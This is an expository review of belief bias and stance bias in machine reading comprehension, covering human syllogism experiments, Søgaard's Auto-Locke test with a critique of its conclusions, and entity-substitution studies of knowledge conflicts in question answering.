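# Belief bias and stance bias in machine reading comprehension models

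## What belief bias and stance bias mean for a reading model

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering a question about a supplied text, called the passage, with correctness judged by the passage. Developers use it to measure how well a language model handles written text. Many practical systems also depend on it. For example, a program that answers questions about a contract is useful only if its answers are based on the contract.

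A model can fail at reading comprehension by misreading the passage. It can also answer, rightly or wrongly, without relying on the passage. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement or choose an answer by how well it agrees with prior belief rather than by what the passage contains or implies. Stance bias arises on disputed topics, when the side a text supports, or the side the model associates with the topic, shifts the model's answer. For a model, "belief" is shorthand for the answer it would give without a passage. That answer comes from its parametric knowledge, the facts and associations that training left in its weights.

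### Four forms of the reading task

In the simplest form of the task, the model copies out a piece of the passage. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains more than 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Each answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the paragraph. For example, one paragraph explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the correct span for the question of what causes precipitation to fall is "gravity".

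Exact match and F1 are the standard scores for such answers. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference answer is a single word, and a model returns "falls under gravity", which contains it. Exact match is 0. Precision is 1/3 because one of the model's three words is correct, and recall is 1 because the model's answer includes the whole reference answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5. The reported F1 is the average over all questions.

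Both scores compare strings, so they sometimes misjudge answers. *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering dataset, reports that its human testers lost marks for writing "0" where the reference answer was "zero". F1 can also give partial credit to a wrong answer. One SQuAD paragraph mentions both the Migratory Bird Conservation Act and the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A model that gives one law in place of the other still earns an F1 of 0.25 because both names contain the word "Act".

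In the original SQuAD the passage always contains an answer, so a model can get by with picking the span that looks most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) therefore added 53,775 questions that the passage does not answer. In the new version, SQuAD 2.0, the model has to report when the answer is not there. The workers who wrote these questions had to make sure that the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, the paragraph about the two bird laws also mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it. A question asks for the treaty's name, and the plausible wrong answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act". About half of the wrong answers that people and programs gave to the unanswerable questions were exactly these planted ones.

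A model scores 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for any other response, on both exact match and F1. This makes the average hard to interpret on its own. A program that always abstained would get an F1 of 48.9 on the SQuAD 2.0 test set. The best of the three models that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang tested got 66.3, and people got 89.5.

Whether a question is answerable depends on the passage alone. The annotation rules in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) give the example of a one-line paragraph in which Cinnamon and Cumin are going out for lunch. "Can Cumin drive?" is unanswerable, even if one could easily find out by asking Cumin. When models write free text, the experimenter must also decide which replies count as abstention. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) uses a list drawn from the replies of the models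 it tested, including "N/A", "IDK" and "None of the above". A different model might decline in words not on the list, and the scorer would then count its reply as an answer.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problems of scoring answers by string matching. *RACE* (2017) introduced a large set of exam questions with four options each. It argues that restricting answers to spans of the passage may be unrealistic and a poor test of comprehension. The correct option need not appear word for word in the passage, so questions can require inference or summary. The score is accuracy, and random guessing earns 25% on average.

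The remaining form gives the model a text and a statement and asks how they are related. The text may entail the statement, contradict it, or do neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Tests of logic often ask only whether the conclusion follows, so "no" covers both contradicted and neutral statements. Much of the psychology of belief bias concerns the neutral ones.

### Belief bias in human readers

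An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. For example, suppose that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, because the cheap ones cannot be addictive. Most people will think this conclusion is false. If it is, at least one of the premises must also be false, but the argument is still valid. In a reading task, the passage takes the place of the premises.

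The modern form of belief bias research comes from an experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They used syllogisms, arguments in which two premises relate three categories. Each conclusion was either valid or invalid and either believable or unbelievable, which gave four kinds of problem. Reversing the terms of a conclusion changed its believability. For example, "some addictive things are not cigarettes" is believable, but hardly anyone accepts that "some cigarettes are not addictive". Twenty-four students solved one problem of each kind. The premises appeared in prose passages of about 80 words, written like current-affairs articles, and the students had to assume that everything in the passage was true, so the task was essentially a reading comprehension test.

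The table gives the smoking example from the first experiment, with "inexpensive" changed to "cheap", and the share of people who accepted the conclusion in each of three experiments. The later two experiments also varied the arrangement of the terms.

| Kind of problem | Premises | Conclusion | Exp. 1 (24 people) | Exp. 2 (64 people) | Exp. 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 86% | 91% |
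| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% | 13% | 6% |

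The invalid problem with a believable conclusion is easy to get wrong. Its premises would hold in a world where every addictive thing was an expensive cigarette and the cheap cigarettes were harmless, but its conclusion would be false there. Yet 22 of the 24 students accepted the argument, the same number as accepted the valid argument for the same conclusion.

Averaged over validity, the students in the first experiment accepted 92% of believable conclusions and 27% of unbelievable ones. Averaged over believability, they accepted 69% of valid conclusions and 50% of invalid ones. Logic had some effect on their answers, but belief had a much larger one. The bias did not depend on the prose passage, since one group in the second experiment saw only the premises and showed the same pattern. It also persisted under stricter instructions. In the third experiment, people were told to answer "yes"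 if and only if the conclusion followed logically, and they still accepted two thirds of the invalid, believable conclusions.

Validity and belief also interact. In the first experiment, people accepted 92% of believable conclusions whether or not they were valid, but they accepted 46% of unbelievable conclusions that were valid and 8% of those that were invalid, a gap of 38 percentage points. Subtracting this gap from the zero gap for believable conclusions gives an interaction of −38 points. The same calculation gives −29 and −23 in the later experiments. At face value, these results suggest that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve.

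Evans and colleagues considered three explanations. People might accept a conclusion if it is believable and examine the argument only if they dislike the conclusion. They might also misunderstand logical necessity. The invalid conclusions were compatible with the premises but not implied by them, and in that case readers could feel free to decide by what they believed. Or the materials might have been unbalanced, since raters had placed the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale and the unbelievable ones only about a point below its middle.

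Recordings of students thinking aloud suggest that selective examination was not the main cause. No premise was mentioned in 43% of the recordings for believable conclusions and 38% of those for unbelievable ones. The gap would have been much larger if selective examination were the main cause, because many more people would have stopped at the conclusion when they found it believable. Even people who worked from the premises to the conclusion accepted 54% of the invalid, believable conclusions and rejected 30% of the valid, unbelievable ones. The remaining explanations were the misunderstanding of necessity and the lopsided materials, and the experiments could not distinguish between them.

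A later objection is that the interaction may have nothing to do with the quality of reasoning. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) make this case in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* using signal detection theory, which models how people make yes-or-no judgements on uncertain evidence. Suppose every argument strikes the reader as more or less strong, and the reader answers "valid" when the strength passes some threshold. The only effect of a believable conclusion might be to lower that threshold. Acceptance would then rise for both valid and invalid arguments, but less for valid ones because their acceptance rate is already close to 100%. The gap in percentage points would shrink even though the reader tells valid from invalid arguments as well as before.

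Their meta-analysis of 22 studies with 993 participants mostly supports this account. Believability did not generally affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones, though it seemed to matter for some people depending on their reasoning ability. The first Plymouth experiment fits less well, because accepting valid and invalid arguments equally often means not telling them apart at all, wherever the threshold lies. That result may well be chance, since 24 people gave one answer of each kind. A model that accepts believable fallacies may likewise reason poorly or just be too ready to answer "valid", and a summary score such as the "content effect" used in later syllogism tests can mix the two.

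The 1983 experiments also had no neutral conclusions, ones about which people hold no opinion, so they could not show whether belief raises acceptance or disbelief lowers it. Evans, Handley and Harper added these controls in *Necessity, possibility and belief* and found that disbelief mainly lowers acceptance. People showed a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions and some extra acceptance of believable ones.

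*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* hypothesizes that language models, like people, endorse an argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. The analogy is easier to draw for belief bias than for most human biases, because belief bias needs no motive and a language model could plausibly share it. As Trippas and colleagues point out, the beliefs that distort syllogistic reasoning are of no particular importance to the reasoner, unlike in motivated reasoning, where people defend a view they care about.

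### The meanings of "stance bias"

A stance is a position for or against something in dispute. "Stance bias" has no settled meaning and is used in at least three ways.

In one use of the term, the bias is the reader's. For example, someone who favours tidal power finds the evidence in an argument against it weaker than they would if the same evidence supported it. A model shows this bias if it judges equally good arguments differently depending on which side they take.

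Stance bias can also mean a hasty guess about which side a text is on. For example, a model that has to label a text as for or against tidal power labels it by topic or tone. A paragraph that praises emission-free nuclear energy and ends by saying that tidal energy should not replace it sounds favourable but argues against tidal power. A paragraph about environmental damage may defend tidal power if its point is that regulation can keep the damage small.

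The remaining use of "stance bias" concerns the text itself. *Differential Bias* (Palomino, Potthast and colleagues, 2022) follows the argumentation theorist Jan Albert van Laar, who says a text has a stance bias when it leaves out one side's arguments. The paper measures this bias as the difference between the number of arguments for and against. A text with four arguments against tidal power and none in favour scores 4, and a text with two of each scores 0. A model could report this bias quite accurately without being biased itself.

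In this report, stance bias covers the reader's partiality and hasty guesses, but not imbalance within a text. The line between stance bias and belief bias isn't sharp. One study that Palomino and colleagues review used "belief bias" for the way students process one-sided arguments. The useful difference is in their subject matter. Belief bias concerns questions that common knowledge answers, such as what makes rain fall, so an experimenter can decide in advance which answer is believable. That is harder with stance bias, because people disagree about which answers to a disputed question are plausible.

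### Two routes to a shortcut

A model that answers from belief or stance is using a shortcut. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) defines shortcuts as correlations in the data that let a model score highly while learning only part of what the task should teach. A model can learn a shortcut at either of two stages of its training.

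Before a model is trained on reading exercises, it is pretrained to predict words in a very large body of ordinary text, where "rain" often appears near "gravity" and "cigarettes" near "addictive". It therefore tends to favor whatever people commonly write. If a passage says that rain falls because of magnetism, this tendency conflicts with the passage. Pretraining can also lead the model to associate a policy with the words of its critics, if critics wrote most of the text about it.

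Fine-tuning, further training on examples of the task itself, adds different regularities, which come from the habits of whoever made the dataset. In one experiment reviewed by Ho and colleagues, researchers trained a model on questions without their passages. It answered 91% correctly on one task of bAbI, a dataset of artificial stories, compared with 93% for the best ordinary model. In a stance dataset, most texts on a given topic might be labeled "against", and a model could then learn to label the topic and ignore the argument.

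In *Using Adversarial Attacks to Reveal the Statistical Bias in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Lin, Zou and Ding (2021) offer some evidence that the two stages have different effects. They took 8,372 answer options from the RACE questions, gave them to models as candidate answers to questions about other passages, and counted how often each stray option outscored all four real ones. Options such as "all the above" did so about 80% of the time. When "A, B and C" replaced one wrong option in each question, the accuracy of RoBERTa-large, the strongest model tested, fell from 84.6% to 29.7%. The models scored each option separately, so they could not check what A, B and C were. Twenty people who took a small version of the test did no worse with stray options than without them.

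Models that had only been pretrained also showed strong preferences among the stray options, but these were unrelated to the same models' preferences after fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overrides the earlier biases and introduces new ones. The evidence for the earlier biases is weaker than it looks, because the layer that scores each option normally learns its weights during fine-tuning, and preferences measured before then may partly reflect arbitrary starting values. A preference for "A, B and C" is also neither a belief nor a stance. Fine-tuning should be less likely to remove a preference for "gravity", because that preference keeps leading to correct answers as long as the training passages agree with common knowledge.

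An ordinary test score does not reveal belief bias when general knowledge and the passage give the same answer. A model that skipped the paragraph on precipitation and relied on general knowledge would also answer "gravity", and exact match would give it full marks. On a test of 1,000 questions where belief and passage agree 950 times, a model that goes strictly by the passage but misreads one in twenty can score 95%. A model that never looks at the passage but knows every common fact can get the same score. The Plymouth students' results show how much such a test can miss. In the first experiment, they were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when the two conflicted.

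Real datasets are less extreme, because many of their questions are about details that nobody knows by heart. A model cannot answer these from prior belief, but it may be able to use a regularity in the dataset instead. The usual test set does not reveal this, because the same people wrote its questions in the same way as the training questions. Testing whether a model reads the passage or guesses requires items on which the passage and the shortcut lead to different answers. Ordinary text contains few such items, so experimenters write their own. The Auto-Locke test, for example, uses simple sentences that contradict common belief.

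## Simple sentences that contradict common belief: the Auto-Locke test

In *Locke's Holiday*, Søgaard (2021) brought the term "belief bias" into research on machine reading. One of his examples is the passage "Washington is a number. Boston is a city", followed by the question "What is Washington?" The answer, "a number", requires no inference. The reading systems he tested consistently answered "a city".

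Søgaard blames pretraining. Many language models learn mainly from Wikipedia, which describes some fiction and contains the occasional falsehood but mostly states things that people believe. A model trained on it associates "Washington" with "city", and he argues that this association can outweigh an eight-word passage. If he is right, such systems should also struggle with jokes, metaphors and words that have changed meaning.

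### Twenty handmade items and ten from real life

Søgaard wrote 20 items by hand. Each passage had to have exactly two clauses, each relating two things, and mention at least three different things in total. The question had to name one relation and one thing and ask for the missing thing. Because the passages are so short, a system that can only copy spans has few candidates to choose from. Some items need no reasoning, and others need a small step, such as "James is not a fan of U2, but of carrots", where the reader has to supply "a fan" a second time.

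Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, answered each of the 20 items. They spent 12 seconds and earned 5 cents per answer. All 60 answers were correct. Søgaard also prints the answers of two systems, ELMo-BiDAF and NAQANet, which each got two of the 20 items right.

He also collected ten items from real life, many of them wordplay or figures of speech. One comes from Twitter: "Indonesia is the Germany of the Asean. So then, Malaysia is the France." Both systems answered that Indonesia is similar to Malaysia. In another, Queen Elizabeth cries "My kingdom for a cough drop", and both systems answered that she wanted her kingdom.

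Belief could explain the Washington error, but it doesn't fit many of the others. In four of the five handmade items that ask why something happened, the word "because" introduces the cause of a different event. For example, Madrid won "because they scored goals", while geometry led to the Celtics' victory. Asked why the Celtics won, both systems answered "they scored goals". They made the same kind of mistake on the other three items, including one where John cries because his wife left him and Mary cries because it is Monday. A system that answers every "why" question with the words after "because" would make all four errors without any beliefs about basketball or Mary. Shortcuts of this kind are well documented. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment in which short trigger phrases made models give the same answer to 72% of the "why" questions in SQuAD. Those models relied heavily on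 the type of question and the words around the answer.

Some items even agree with common belief. One real-life passage calls Potter "a shining example of the melting pot that is America". Asked what a melting pot is, both systems answered "Potter", although common knowledge also suggests the correct answer, "America". A handmade item says that Black, the lead in Pixies, has red as his favorite color. NAQANet answered that Black is "red". Knowledge of the band would have helped here, because its singer does go by the name Black Francis.

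### From 20 templates to 11,699 items

Twenty items are too few to establish a general weakness, as Søgaard acknowledges. He therefore used them as templates and generated a larger test, Auto-Locke, by replacing their words. The Washington template shows how this works:

1. Mark the words to replace. "Washington" is the subject of the question, "number" is the answer, and "Boston" and "city" are fillers.
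2. Draw a new subject and a new answer at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, keeping the original parts of speech. One draw gave "ranch" and "lobe".
3. Find the two nearest neighbours of the new subject in GloVe and use them as fillers. GloVe represents each word as a list of numbers, 50 in this case, computed from the words that occur near it in Wikipedia and news text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The neighbours of "ranch" were "vineyard" and "inn".
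4. Put the words into the template. The passage becomes "Ranch is a lobe. Vineyard is an inn", the question is "What is ranch?", and the correct answer is "lobe".

Søgaard made 1,000 draws for each template and kept those whose subject was in GloVe's vocabulary. That left 11,699 of 20,000.

The procedure changes what the items test. In the original, the wrong answer "city" is also what people believe Washington to be. Nobody believes that a ranch is an inn, but the two words appear in similar texts, so a system that answers "inn" relies on an association between words, which is weaker than a belief.

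The random words also make the sentences strange in ways that have little to do with belief. Names like "Washington" take no article, so replacing one with an ordinary noun gives "Ranch is a lobe". Another generated passage reads "A she-oak likes compositae, but dyspnea is the best friend of a goosefoot." The question is what a goosefoot likes the most. To reach the right answer, "dyspnea", the reader has to accept that a plant can like things, that shortness of breath can be its best friend, and that it likes its best friend most.

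Søgaard reports human answers only for the handmade items, so nobody knows how well people would do on Auto-Locke. They might do well on the ranch item and less well on the goosefoot one. Experimenters design adversarial reading tests to mislead models but not people. Ho and colleagues recommend checking whether the items in these tests are valid and natural, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or the item. They cite a survey of 378 people in which a large share of adversarial examples fell short of human standards of quality, though those examples came from tasks other than reading comprehension.

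### Scores of the four systems

Søgaard tested four systems built on designs from the late 2010s. BiDAF represents words as GloVe vectors, processes text word by word with a recurrent network, and compares each word of the passage with the question. ELMo-BiDAF is BiDAF with ELMo, a pretrained language model that gives a word different representations in different sentences. TransformerQA is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a larger pretrained model. NAQANet has an extra component for answers that are counts or the results of arithmetic. It was trained on DROP, a dataset about Wikipedia passages that includes questions with such answers. The other three were trained on SQuAD 2.0.

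The table gives the scores in percent. The SQuAD 2.0 figures are leaderboard results that Søgaard quotes for comparison.

| System | Auto-Locke exact match | Auto-Locke F1 | SQuAD 2.0 exact match | SQuAD 2.0 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 15.9 | 27.6 | 59.2 | 62.1 |
| ELMo-BiDAF | 30.4 | 34.6 | 59.3 | 62.3 |
| TransformerQA | 26.7 | 39.0 | 86.5 | 89.4 |
| NAQANet | 9.6 | 17.4 | 80.9 | 87.8 |

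All four systems did badly on Auto-Locke. If a system chose at random among "lobe", "vineyard" and "inn" in the ranch item, it would be right a third of the time, and no system reached that rate of exact matches on the whole test. (Random choice would do worse on templates with more candidates, and a system also loses the point if it copies a word too many.)

The drop from SQuAD 2.0 is harder to interpret because abstaining is the correct response to nearly half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions (4,332 of 8,862), whereas every Auto-Locke question has an answer. BiDAF's 62.1 on SQuAD 2.0 is only about 13 points above the score for always abstaining, so it is not strong evidence of careful reading.

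Some of the SQuAD 2.0 figures also seem to belong to other systems. The two BiDAF rows match scores that Rajpurkar and colleagues published in 2018. The first is their score for a BiDAF variant that can abstain, and the second, listed for ELMo-BiDAF, is their score for DocQA without ELMo. DocQA with ELMo scored 66.3. NAQANet's 87.8 is surprisingly high for a system not trained on SQuAD. In a student project, *CNN and RNN Hybrid Reading Comprehension Systems*, Liang and Yang trained QANet, the design that NAQANet extends, on SQuAD 2.0 and got an F1 of 63.6 on the development set.

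Søgaard concludes that newer systems with better benchmark scores show more belief bias. He writes that ELMo-BiDAF is 1.5 to 2% worse than the others on SQuAD 2.0 but "by far the best" on Auto-Locke, by 15 to 20%. His table does not support this. ELMo-BiDAF is 27 F1 points behind TransformerQA on SQuAD 2.0. On Auto-Locke, it leads TransformerQA by 3.7 points on exact match but trails it by 4.4 points on F1. Elsewhere, he describes the two as "on par" on Auto-Locke.

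BiDAF, the simplest system, gives even less support to the claim that stronger language models bring more belief bias. It came third on both scores, though it has no pretrained language model and so should have done best if the claim were right. Adding ELMo nearly doubled its exact match, from 15.9 to 30.4, where the claim implies a drop. Part of that gain may come from the way Søgaard built the test. He chose fillers whose GloVe vectors resembled the subject's, and BiDAF represents words with GloVe vectors, so it may have had unusual difficulty telling "ranch" and "vineyard" apart.

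NAQANet's last place is the best evidence for the claim, but NAQANet was also trained on different data and has a component that is useless on this test. The table covers only four systems, and they differ in several ways at once, so it can't show what makes one more biased than another.

### The distractor control

A distractor is a wrong candidate answer that resembles the right one or the subject of the question. Distractors were already known to mislead reading models. In 2017, Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages, and systems often took their answer from it. To show that his finding was different, Søgaard points out that his passages are much shorter, that his distractors come before the answer in some items and after it in others, and that some distractors are of a different type from the answer.

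Søgaard also ran a control with the Washington template and NAQANet. With GloVe neighbours as fillers, NAQANet's exact match on 500 generated items was 15%. When he drew all four words at random from WordNet, it rose to 21%. One of the random items is "Bondsman is a winning post. Megillah is a giantism." NAQANet answered "Megillah" when asked what a bondsman is. Søgaard infers that distractors cause only a tiny fraction of the errors and that the main cause is the conflict between the passage and common belief.

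The first half of the inference is reasonable, at least for this system and template. The error rate fell from 85% to 79%, so related fillers account for about 6 of the 85 points. The drop is probably not due to chance, since its 95% margin of error is about 5 points if both conditions had 500 items.

With random fillers, NAQANet is still wrong 79% of the time, but this control does not show why. The missing articles, the rare words, the unusually short passages and the training on DROP could all contribute. Ho and colleagues give an example of a model failing on similarly simple sentences. Given the passage "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor" and asked who is not an actor, the model answered "Mark". Nobody has prior beliefs about Aaron and Mark, so the model must have failed for a reason other than belief, perhaps because it ignored the word "not".

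Auto-Locke has no matched set of items that agree with belief, so its scores combine belief bias with every other difficulty of the items. Søgaard would have needed such a set to attribute the errors to belief. For example, "Washington is a city. Boston is a number" has the same words and form as the original, but its right answer is believable. If a system got 90% of such items right and 20% of the originals, belief would be the obvious explanation. If it got 20% of both, the sentences would be too odd for it.

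The random items are also a poor test of belief. People would say, if asked, that a bondsman is not a winning post, but few have ever considered it. The Washington item differs because what Washington is has an established answer, and the passage includes that answer where it is incorrect. In the bondsman item, no candidate is more believable than the others, and NAQANet's answer, "Megillah", is as absurd as the right one.

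Belief could cause errors by making a system more likely to choose a believable answer or less likely to choose an unbelievable one. Random fillers remove the first effect, so Søgaard's explanation requires the system to avoid "winning post" and then choose something equally unbelievable. That is possible, but the control provides no evidence for it. The Washington example seems to show the first effect, and the closest thing to a measurement of that effect is the 6 points that Søgaard attributes to distractors and sets aside.

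A breakdown of the wrong answers, like the count of planted answers for SQuAD 2.0, would have shown how often a system gave the associated word, such as "city" or "inn", and how often it copied the wrong part of the passage.

The remedy depends on why the systems fail. Søgaard suggests training reading systems on fiction and disinformation, or on artificial examples that contradict common belief, though he leaves open whether that would be enough. Such training might weaken the link between "Washington" and "city", but it would not obviously help a system that looks for the word "because".

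### Later models

There seem to be no published Auto-Locke results for models later than those first tested. One reason may be that the data are hard to get. The entry for Søgaard's paper in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research in the field, links to the paper and a video but not to a dataset. Ho and colleagues leave Auto-Locke out of their table of 15 adversarial methods for reading comprehension.

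*LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty, 2024) provides the nearest evidence on newer models, though it uses a different test. Unlike Auto-Locke, it compares passages that contradict common knowledge with matched passages that agree with it, and it uses invented names as a neutral control. On plain statements, LLaMA 2, Mixtral and GPT-4 with one of two prompts did about as well on the contradictory passages as on the matched ones. GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 with the other prompt, did clearly worse on the contradictory passages. Some models from 2023 could therefore read a simple false statement correctly, so current ones may not answer "a city".

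### Human readers and human judges

The 60 correct answers to the handmade items show that those items have clear answers, but not that people are free of belief bias. The students tested by Evans and colleagues often accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but they had to work out what followed from the premises, whereas Søgaard's workers could mostly copy a phrase. Søgaard also notes that people seem to process sentences that conflict with their knowledge more slowly, even if they understand them in the end.

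A human score also depends on how the experimenter collects it. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar and colleagues gathered an average of 4.8 answers per question and scored the majority answer, which hides individual mistakes. They suggest the original SQuAD's human score was too low because it came from one person's answers. Søgaard also took a majority vote, but this made no difference because nobody answered wrongly.

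Comparisons between people and models can also depend on whether the people can reread the statements. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) revisits a report that language models understand simple English statements less well than people do. The 2025 study used the same statements but split the human participants into a group that could reread them and a group that could not. It argues that the earlier report overestimated people and underestimated the models because of its design and how it coded answers. A person who can look back at "Ranch is a lobe" has an easier task than one who has to remember it, so a fair comparison using Auto-Locke would also need to control for rereading.

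People's expectations can also distort an evaluation when they judge models instead of answering questions themselves. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) studies this effect using tools that highlight the words that most influenced a model's answer. A common way to test such a tool is to ask people to predict the model's answer, right or wrong. If the highlighting helps them predict it, the tool presumably reveals something about how the model works. But if the model is usually right, people can also succeed by ignoring the highlighting and giving the correct answer.

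González and colleagues therefore included a deliberately bad model, which they trained to return the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. For example, if asked when the Latin version of the word "Norman" was first recorded, it should answer "recorded". For comparison, they also included a good model, fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0 in the usual way. For each item, participants saw a passage and a question, marked the answer they expected from the model, and then saw its actual answer. The analysis covers 123 participants and leaves out the first 15 items each of them saw.

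Without highlighting, people predicted the bad model's answer only 16% of the time and marked the correct answer 48% of the time. They failed to discover the rule even though they saw the model's answer after every item. They predicted 69% of its answers with highlighting by gradients, the simpler of two methods, and 58% with integrated gradients. For the good model, they did better with integrated gradients, predicting 84% of its answers compared with 79% with gradients. Someone who tested only the good model would have picked the method that was less helpful for predicting the bad one.

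A second experiment asked people to choose the better of two models from the highlighted words alone. When choosing between the good model and the bad one, they were correct 89% of the time with gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When the alternative was a mediocre model about 20 F1 points below the good one, they were correct 85% of the time with gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, little better than chance.

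González and colleagues attribute these results to belief bias, but they use the term loosely. The correct answers in the first experiment came from the passages, so a participant who marked one may have read carefully without relying on any prior belief about Normans. The mistake was expecting the model to answer as a sensible reader would. That is a reasonable first guess about an unfamiliar model, but people should have dropped it after seeing the bad model's answers. Without highlighting, people marked the correct answer less than half the time even for the good model, which suggests that some were guessing or not paying attention.

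The study still matters for human checks of reading tests. A worker who judges whether "a city" correctly answers "What is Washington?" without going back to the passage will probably approve it, and the evaluation will miss the error it was meant to catch. González and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on their beliefs, and workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry. They recommend clear instructions, pay that rewards accuracy over speed, and fictional subject matter where it suits the task. For tests like Auto-Locke, it would also help to have people answer a sample of the generated items and a matched set of believable ones. Any difference between their results on the two sets would measure their belief bias, which could be compared with the model's.

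## Passages in which the true answer is replaced by a false one

Auto-Locke had no matched passages that agreed with belief. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made matched pairs by editing real passages. They took passages from which a model had answered a question correctly, replaced the answer with a false one and asked the same question again. The unedited passage serves as the control. If the model still gives the old answer, it is probably relying on parametric knowledge, since the passage no longer contains that answer.

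### Swapping one name for another

One of the passages states that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" The substitution takes three steps:

1. Check the type of the answer. A program that recognizes names in text sorts answers into people, dates, numbers, organizations and locations. Questions whose answers fit none of these types drop out. "Germany" is a location.
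2. Choose a substitute, in this case "Taiwan", another location.
3. Replace every mention of "Germany" in the passage with "Taiwan". The question stays the same, and the correct answer is now "Taiwan".

The model in this example answered "Germany" both before and after the change.

Longpre and colleagues used four kinds of substitute. The table shows each kind for a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven. They graded 80 to 100 examples of each kind themselves, checking whether the substitute fit grammatically and whether the answer they marked in the edited passage matched the intended one.

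| Kind | Where the substitute comes from | Replaces "Saint Peter" | Grammatical | Intended answer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Another answer of the same type in the dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | An entity of the same type with a chosen number of Wikipedia views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% | not measured |
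| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| None (original passage) | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The researchers themselves missed the intended answer in 18% of the corpus substitutions, compared with 9% of the original passages, so even a careful reader would not score 100% on this test.

### The memorization ratio

The main model was T5, a pretrained model that generates free-form answers. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned it on Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. During training, each question came with one passage chosen by a retriever, a program that searches for relevant text, and some of these passages did not contain the answer. In the test, the passage always contained either the original answer or the substitute.

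The analysis covers only questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. Without this restriction, a wrong answer on the edited passage might only mean that the model never understood the question. Exact match then sorts the new answers into three groups: the original answer, the substitute, and anything else. The memorization ratio compares the shares of the first two:

M = original / (original + substitute)

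Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly with the original passages. When the passages are edited, it gives the original answer 18 times, the substitute 42 times and something else 40 times. The ratio is 18 / (18 + 42) = 30%. A model that gave the original answer 3 times, the substitute 7 times and something else 90 times would also get 30%, although it rarely gave the answer in the passage. Readers therefore need the share of other answers to interpret the ratio.

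The restriction also doesn't ensure that a model knows the answer from memory, since it may have found "Germany" only by reading the original passage. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that low memorization ratios include such questions. If a model doesn't know whom the United States fought, its answer "Taiwan" doesn't show how it handles a conflict between its memory and the passage.

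### How often the old answer survived

T5's memorization ratio was 29.5% on the questions from its own training set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, and only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. On NewsQA, a dataset about news articles, it was 9.3%.

Much of the ratio here therefore reflects memory of the fine-tuning data. The model may answer "Germany" because it saw that question with that answer, which is a narrower failing than trusting common knowledge over the passage. But the 1.5% is only weak evidence that general knowledge has little influence, since the model may not have known many of those answers.

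The model often gave neither the original answer nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 such cases after corpus substitutions. In 47.5% of them, the model made up an answer that was not in the passage. For example, when an edited passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". Another 20% were variants of the original or the substitute that exact match missed, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Alias substitutions, which introduce no falsehood, also led to other answers at least 15% of the time, so some of the damage comes from the edit itself.

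### What made models rely on memory

Larger models relied on memory more. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned versions of T5 with 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The ratio measuring this reliance rose from under 15% to at least 50% on training questions and on new questions with familiar answers. It also rose for the largest model on questions with unfamiliar answers.

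Poor retrieval during training also raised the ratio, which was higher the less often the training passages contained the answer. This makes sense because when the passages lack the answer, a model can only get the question right in training by learning the answer itself. Training on passages that always contained the answer almost eliminated the problem. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA for a model trained to read several passages at once. It also found that reliance on memory grew when the retrieved passages contained the answer less often.

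A model that can only copy spans has a ratio near zero, because it cannot write "Germany" if the word is not in the passage. This restriction prevents one kind of error but does not make the model reliable. The version of RoBERTa that Longpre and colleagues tested gave some other answer at least 15% of the time on questions it had previously got right, and 27% of the time on NewsQA.

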